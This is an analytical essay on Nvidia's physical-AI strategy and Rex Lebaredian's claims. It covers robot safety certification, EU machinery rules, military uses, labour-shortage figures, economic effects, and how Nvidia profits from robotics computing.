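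Besides simulation, Nvidia uses a safety system called Halos, which it launched for cars in 2025 and brought to robots in June 2026. Halos covers the processor and software as well as testing. IGX Thor, an Nvidia processor for robots, has also received a safety certificate from the German testing body TÜV Rheinland, as 권 reported from the December 2026 GTC conference in Washington. Certificates of this kind mainly concern whether a system detects its own faults and responds safely. They are useful because a corrupted memory cell can injure someone as easily as a bad decision can. But certifying the processor does not ensure that the policy it runs makes good decisions.

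The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more specific than Lebaredian about human control. It requires driverless mobile machines to have a supervisor who can receive information from the machine remotely and can start it, stop it or bring it to a safe position. It does not require the supervisor to approve each action. The safe position matters especially for humanoids, because a walking robot that loses power falls over, perhaps onto someone.

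The regulation also requires an outside body to assess a machine if a self-evolving machine-learning system performs one of its safety functions, such as detecting a person in the way. A manufacturer that uses a conventional sensor for this may avoid the outside assessment, even if a learned model controls everything else. That would often be good engineering anyway, because a sensor that slows the robot whenever someone comes within two metres can be tested far more thoroughly than a foundation model.

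### Weapons, hackers and shared faults

When TIME raised military uses of robots, Lebaredian replied, "I don't know if it's a worry of mine." He argued that people had already created frightening technologies and had still reached some understanding of what was acceptable. The bans on chemical and biological weapons partly support his argument, but robots are a harder case. A humanoid that can carry boxes can probably carry a rifle, and inspectors would struggle to tell the two uses apart.

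Robot makers no longer agree on whether to arm their robots. Duncan's *Killer robots are on the horizon* describes Foundation, a company launched in 2024. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, rejects other leading firms' promises not to arm their robots, arguing that China and Russia don't share the restraint. Paul Scharre, who writes about military AI, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that military incentives make a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic, and argued for narrower "circuit breakers". A speaker at the Aspen Security Forum predicted that the human in the loop would become a human on the loop, who sets the criteria and leaves the machine to meet them. Armed forces could do that and still say, in Lebaredian's words, that there was a human somewhere in the process.

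On The TED AI Show he did not mention hackers, criminals or models with flawed goals, even though the host asked him directly what could go wrong. He didn't address them in his answers to TIME or the remarks Gizmodo quoted either, apart from telling TIME that all technology can be used for good or bad. Hackers are a particular problem for his main safeguard, because anyone who breaks into a fleet's remote controls could halt all its machines or prevent its owners from halting them.

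His plan to adapt one general model to many machines also risks spreading the same fault to all of them. If the base model often fails to recognise people in wheelchairs, a warehouse arm, a delivery cart and a drone that use it may all have that fault. Separate narrow models would make mistakes too, but they would be less likely to share the same ones.

### "We just don't have enough labor"

TIME also asked Lebaredian in January 2025 whether humanoids would displace workers. He answered that human societies are a kind of pyramid scheme, in which each generation counts on the next to support it, and that in many places the next generation will be smaller. He said robots are "the only hope we have of producing the services we need".

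The demographic problem is real, and countries do respond to it with machines. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries with faster-ageing workforces adopted more industrial robots. But robots are not the "only hope", because countries can also turn to immigration, later retirement and ordinary automation. Robots also solve only half of the problem he described, since a robot can carry meals in a care home but pays no pension contributions. A government that funds pensions from wages would have to tax the robots' output or their owners.

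In October 2025 Lebaredian turned from population to particular jobs, telling Gizmodo that nearly every country has openings "nobody wants to fill", usually because the work is dull, dirty or dangerous. He gave mining as an example. The case for robots in dangerous work is strong even without a labor shortage, because losing a robot in an accident costs only money. For dull work, his claim should be limited to the wage on offer, since employers can also attract people by paying more.

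One of Lebaredian's examples on The TED AI Show was truck driving, which he called a bottleneck because there are too few drivers. But self-driving trucks that could fill those vacancies could also do the work of the more than two million Americans who already drive heavy trucks, and a company that bought them would have little reason to keep its existing drivers. His best example was robots pulling weeds one at a time across thousands of acres, so that farmers could use less pesticide. That would displace few workers, because paying people to do it would cost too much and hardly anyone does it now.

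By December 2026 Lebaredian had changed his emphasis, telling the Washington conference that the future depends on using people and machines together as efficiently as possible. One example 권 gives is an AI system that advises heavy equipment operators. Employers often decide whether such help replaces staff. SiliconANGLE described a healthcare executive's hope that self-driving wheelchairs would take patients to the kerb and give clinicians more time at the bedside. A hospital short of money could instead use them to employ fewer people.

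### How many jobs are open?

Reported figures for the American labour shortage that Lebaredian wants robots to fill differ by a factor of nine. The Hill's *What's next for physical AI in the US* (2026) gives 409,000 unfilled manufacturing jobs in August 2025. That is in line with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey, which counts jobs that employers are actively trying to fill at the end of the month. Gizmodo's figure of "over half a million", from October 2025, is at least a fifth higher and would have been about right in 2024.

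권's report of the December 2026 talk gives the number as 3.8 million in manufacturing, plus 300,000 in construction. The manufacturing figure matches a 2024 projection by the consulting firm Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute that manufacturers would need 3.8 million new workers between 2024 and 2033. Most would replace people who retire, and about half of the jobs, 1.9 million, could go unfilled. The figure can't be a count of current vacancies. US manufacturers employ about 12.7 million people, so 3.8 million vacancies would mean that nearly one job in four was empty, when the official rate is around 3 per cent. The construction figure looks like a count of current vacancies, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

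Even 409,000 overstates the shortage, because some jobs are always open while people move between employers. It is also small compared with the 12.7 million filled jobs. If factory robots sold in large numbers, most of the money from them would have to come from jobs that people already hold.

Nvidia's other message about jobs doesn't fit well with the worker shortage. Lebaredian said in Washington that investment in AI infrastructure had supported 5.5 million American jobs and that factory building and related work was creating about 300,000 in manufacturing. Takahashi (2026), in *Nvidia touts data center contributions to the economy*, reports similar figures from Ian Buck, another Nvidia vice president, who added that AI had created one million net new jobs since mid-2023. The jobs "supported" can include some that would have existed anyway. If manufacturers can't find workers, 300,000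 new manufacturing jobs will make the shortage worse or draw people from other employers. New jobs are mainly a benefit when people need work, but Lebaredian says America has too few workers.

### From GDP to wages

In May 2026 Lebaredian told The Hill that if companies could produce any number of machines able to do much of what only people can do now, those machines would be a "generator" of gross domestic product. He pointed to the strong correlation between a country's population and its output. He had also argued on The TED AI Show that physical AI is almost like adding people to the population.

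The correlation is real but a poor guide to living standards, which depend on output per person. India produces roughly four times as much as Switzerland with about 160 times as many people, so the average Swiss is far richer. The comparison with population understates the benefit of robots, because a robot adds to output without adding anyone who has to share it.

Output per person can still rise without most people gaining. Suppose 100 people produce 100 units of goods and robots add another 100. Output per person doubles from one unit to two. But if ten people own all the robots and keep everything they produce, those ten now have 11 units each and the other 90 still have one. The 90 could even end up with less, because no employer will pay a person $20 an hour for work that a robot does equally well for $5. They could also gain if robots make goods cheaper or if the government taxes the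 owners and shares out the money. Lebaredian's argument is about total output and doesn't address how it would be divided.

He went further on the podcast and asked why manufactured intelligence would not bring "radical abundance". One reason it would not is that robots make only some things plentiful. If the work a robot can do accounts for 30 per cent of the price of a house, free robots would cut the price by at most 30 per cent at first. Robots might later make timber and cement cheaper too, but they can't make more land near the centre of a city.

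Lebaredian appeals to history when discussing displaced workers. He told Gizmodo that people have always feared that a growing population would run out of jobs, and that "we've always figured out how to create more work for ourselves". But a growing population also creates work, because the new people spend their wages. Robots don't earn wages, and although their owners may spend the profits, they won't necessarily spend them on anything the displaced workers can make.

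Research on earlier industrial robots partly supports him. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American labour markets between 1990 and 2007 and estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers cut the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 17 countries over a similar period and found that robots raised annual productivity growth by about 0.36 percentage points without significantly reducing total employment, although the share of low-skilled workers in employment fell. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots eliminated factory jobs but that growth in services offset the losses. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reviews estimates for AI more broadly, calls the effects on GDP and the labour force uncertain.

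All three robot studies are about machines built or programmed for particular jobs. A welder who lost work to a welding robot could move to a warehouse job, because the robot could not do that work. Lebaredian wants to build a robot that could do both, and GR00T 2 can already learn many new tasks from five demonstrations.

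## 2024 to 2026: what Nvidia gains from the claim

A company that builds a robot around a learned model needs computing at three stages, and Nvidia sells a computer for each. DGX systems, which are groups of GPUs in a data centre, train the model. RTX PRO servers run Omniverse and Cosmos, which produce training data and test the model. Jetson Thor, a small, power-efficient computer, runs the finished model inside the robot. Lebaredian told analysts in August 2025 that all three share one architecture, so developers can move software between them, according to SiliconANGLE. This saves developers work and gives customers who buy one of the computers a reason to buy the others.

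Galbot, a Chinese robot maker, is an example of how Nvidia makes money from robotics. Nvidia says Galbot used Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab to develop DexGraspNet, a large dataset of ways for robot hands to grasp things, and uses Jetson Thor to control the hands in real time. The two simulators are open source, so Galbot pays only for the GPUs that run them. It also received the first batch of Thor computers, according to zhangxinyue (2025), who prices a developer kit at $3,499.

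Nvidia would find it hardest to sell to Galbot at the training stage. The US bars Nvidia's most powerful AI chips from China but allows its robot and car chips, according to Skykiwi's *Nvidia Wants To Run The World's Robots. China Is An Eager Customer* (2026), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article. An American robot maker could buy all three computers, or rent GPUs from a cloud company that has already paid Nvidia for them.

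The computer inside the robot earns Nvidia little so far. *Physical AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), puts the hardware cost of a humanoid at $50,000 to $500,000 (VerWey, 2026). At the kit price, a Thor would be 0.7 to 7 per cent of that. Figure, one of the best-known humanoid makers, had only just built its 1,000th robot in August 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. A thousand Thors would cost about $3.5 million, which Nvidia took in roughly every four minutes that autumn. For now, Nvidia has much more to gain from the data-centre computers that developers use before a robot ships.

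### Picks and shovels

Lebaredian told Fortune in 2025 that Nvidia's strategy is to supply the picks and shovels. A supplier earns money from all its customers, including those whose products fail. Nvidia sells to both Waymo and Tesla, which compete in robotaxis. If Nvidia launched its own robotaxi, both would have a reason to look for another supplier.

Building robots would probably also be a worse business. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products. VerWey describes much of the supply chain for robot parts as commoditised, with slim margins. Lebaredian gave the analysts a more modest reason for not building robots, that "no one company can solve all of these problems", and said Nvidia was building the "core computational part". His reason is sound, but the commercial reasons alone would probably have kept Nvidia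 from building robots.

Nvidia has come close to selling a robot. China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026) describes a robotics system for university researchers that Nvidia announced in June 2026. The Chinese company Unitree makes the nearly six-foot-tall body, and Sharpa of Singapore makes the hands. Nvidia supplies the computer, the GR00T models and the simulators.

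Nvidia also invests in robot companies. Parekh lists Figure, Skild AI, Field AI and Neura Robotics. These stakes weaken the comparison with selling picks and shovels, because their value depends on whether the robot companies succeed. Some of the money Nvidia invests can also come back as orders for its computers, and those orders are weaker evidence of demand than orders from companies it has not funded.

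### Why the models are free

Developers can download and modify Cosmos and GR00T for free. An Nvidia representative told the Journal that the company shares them because "a broad ecosystem" will build physical AI. The Journal and VerWey both compare the strategy to CUDA, which tied a generation of developers to Nvidia's chips. A developer who starts from GR00T still has to adapt it, test it in simulation and run it on a robot, and each step takes computing that Nvidia sells.

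This benefits small companies, which could never record as much video as GR00T 2 learned from. If they later want to leave Nvidia, they can move a downloaded model to another company's chips, but they may also have to replace their simulators and retrain their engineers.

MERICS's *Embodied AI* finds that China's humanoid industry depends on Nvidia's chips and software. Some Chinese companies are already testing chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers in case Washington extends its export restrictions. Harry Qin, who co-founded a startup that uses Nvidia's tools, told the Journal that homegrown alternatives were not "top of mind right now" but that he could see a time when they would be.

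Kyal (2026) reports in *Nvidia postQ* that Nvidia also agreed in September 2026 to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The purchase would give Nvidia control of a site where developers find its competitors' free models as well as its own.

### A larger purpose for Omniverse

Nvidia first sold Omniverse as a tool for designers and factory planners. When the business version went on general sale in late 2021, subscriptions started at about $9,000 a year. In March 2022 Nvidia told investors that Omniverse software had a potential market of $150 billion. Reaching that figure at the starting price would have taken nearly 17 million subscriptions.

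Nvidia did not report Omniverse's sales separately. It announced Omniverse news under "professional visualization", a business that mostly sold graphics chips for workstations and brought in about $1.5 billion in the year to January 2024. Omniverse's sales were therefore a tiny fraction of the market Nvidia had described.

Robots could greatly expand the use of the software. A company needs roughly one design licence per designer, so the number of designers limits sales. A simulator that produces training data has no such limit, because a developer can always pay for the computing to run more hours of practice. If Lebaredian is right that the data must come from simulation, money that developers would have spent on filming people and operating robots remotely will go to GPUs instead.

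GR00T 2 learned mainly from recordings, but Nvidia still earns money because learning from video also takes GPUs. It would lose more if the conventionally engineered robots that Ken Goldberg favours turned out to be good enough for most jobs, because an arm with a well-designed gripper and ordinary code doesn't need a data centre. Nvidia therefore has the most at stake in Lebaredian's belief that large general models will beat machines engineered for one job.

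### Ten billion dollars out of 303 billion

Physical AI brings Nvidia about $10 billion a year from products for robots, cars and drones, the Journal reported in August 2026. Nvidia had given two earlier figures. The Energy Mag reported $6 billion for the fiscal year to January 2026, and moomoo's *Nvidia Q1 FY2027 earnings conference call*, a transcript from May, has more than $9 billion for the previous 12 months. Adding up the quarterly totals that Nvidia publishes gives the share of revenue each time:

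| Twelve months to | Physical AI | All Nvidia revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $6 billion | $215.9 billion | 2.8% |
| April 2026 | over $9 billion | $253.5 billion | at least 3.6% |
| July 2026 | about $10 billion | $303.0 billion | 3.3% |

Outsiders can't easily check these figures, because Nvidia's revenue tables have no line for physical AI. The closest was automotive, which Nvidia (2026) put at $2.3 billion for the year to January, well under half of the $6 billion. In May Nvidia moved cars and robots into a new category, Edge Computing, along with PCs, game consoles, workstations and mobile-network base stations. The change made physical AI harder to follow, although Jensen Huang told analysts it would help them understand the business. Edge Computing brought in $25.2 billion in the four quarters to July, and the tables don't show how much of that came from gaming.

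Unless Nvidia changed its definition, its physical AI revenue must include some sales from outside Edge Computing. The 12-month total rose by about $3 billion between January and April, so physical AI revenue must have been about $3 billion higher in the quarter to April 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. Edge Computing as a whole grew by only $1.4 billion between those two quarters, and rounding can't explain the whole difference. The rest most likely came from data-centre GPUs that carmakers and robot developers use for training and simulation.

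Nvidia announced Huang's resignation as chief executive in November 2026. He had forecast that physical AI revenue would grow tenfold within a decade, which would take growth of about 26 per cent a year and bring it to about $100 billion. Nvidia's total revenue had doubled in a year and reached $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026 alone. Physical AI could therefore meet Huang's forecast and still shrink as a share of Nvidia's revenue for some years.

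Humanoids would contribute little to the $100 billion. Nvidia quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that the humanoid market will reach $38 billion in 2035. If 7 per cent of that were spent on the computers inside the robots, Nvidia would earn less than $3 billion even by supplying all the computers. Huang said in July that he expected self-driving cars to be the first sizeable robotics market.

Physical AI is more valuable to Nvidia as a source of new customers. Large cloud and internet companies provided $60.1 billion, or 52 per cent, of its revenue in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Huang had told analysts in May that there were only five or six such customers. If they cut their spending, sales to carmakers and factories would offset some of the lost revenue. The prospect of those sales also gives investors a reason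 to hold the shares. Lebaredian probably gains from that too, because Nvidia pays its staff partly in stock, which cost it $6.4 billion in the year to January 2026.

### The phrase in Washington

The term "physical AI" has also entered government documents. The House Science Committee's *Robots Made in America* (2026), a staff briefing for members before a hearing on 21 April, introduces physical AI in two sentences and cites Nvidia's online glossary for both. Nvidia seems to have had no other direct influence. The witness list had a robot maker, two trade associations and an economist, but nobody from Nvidia, and the briefing does not repeat the company's forecasts.

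VerWey quotes Nvidia's prediction that everything that moves will become an autonomous robotic system, but he takes his working definition of physical AI from Cadence, a maker of chip-design software. He calls the gap between impressive demonstrations and millions of affordable robots "enormous". His statistics use the International Federation of Robotics' definition of a robot, which excludes driverless cars, so by that definition much of Nvidia's physical AI revenue is unrelated to robots.

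Definitions matter more when they affect public spending. VerWey finds that batteries, motors and sensors improve far more slowly than software, and that Asian and European companies control key components. A law that treated robotics mainly as a branch of AI could fund more computing, where Nvidia leads, and neglect the motors and gears that American robot makers have to import.

Lebaredian also made the case himself at Nvidia's December 2026 conference in Washington, where he linked the revival of American manufacturing to people and machines working together. Nvidia went further in its results for the quarter to October 2025, saying that it and companies including Caterpillar, Foxconn and Toyota were "driving America's reindustrialization with physical AI".

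But Nvidia sells the same robot computers to China, which shipped around 90 per cent of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026. Nvidia earns money whichever country builds the robots, so growth in its physical AI sales would not show that American factories were reviving.

### How far the interest should count

Lebaredian's overstatements mostly favour Nvidia. Calling $100 trillion of output a market makes robotics look larger, and calling simulation the "only way" makes Nvidia's simulators look indispensable. Someone with no stake would probably make some mistakes in the other direction. He has also volunteered facts that don't help him, such as that he misjudged who would buy Omniverse. His stake is a good reason to check his figures and absolute claims, but it isn't evidence about whether a robot trained in simulation will climb real stairs.

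Nvidia's long investment suggests that Lebaredian is sincere. Fortune notes that the company had spent a decade on software, chips and simulators for robots and self-driving cars, though these were a very small part of its sales for most of that time. His forecast could still be wrong, however, and Nvidia may have been just as sincere about the $150 billion market for Omniverse.

Agreement from companies that don't share Nvidia's interest is better evidence. Nvidia has invested in Figure and Skild AI, so their enthusiasm adds little. VerWey reports that Amazon says physical AI "is about to change everything for robotics". Amazon's view deserves more weight because it has a million robots at work and would lose money on bad ones.

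Google provides the strongest support for the claim. It also sells computing, so it has an interest in the claim, but it designs its own AI chips and has little reason to promote Nvidia's. Its DeepMind laboratory also builds general models for robots. In 2021 DeepMind bought MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used in robotics research, which it now offers for free.
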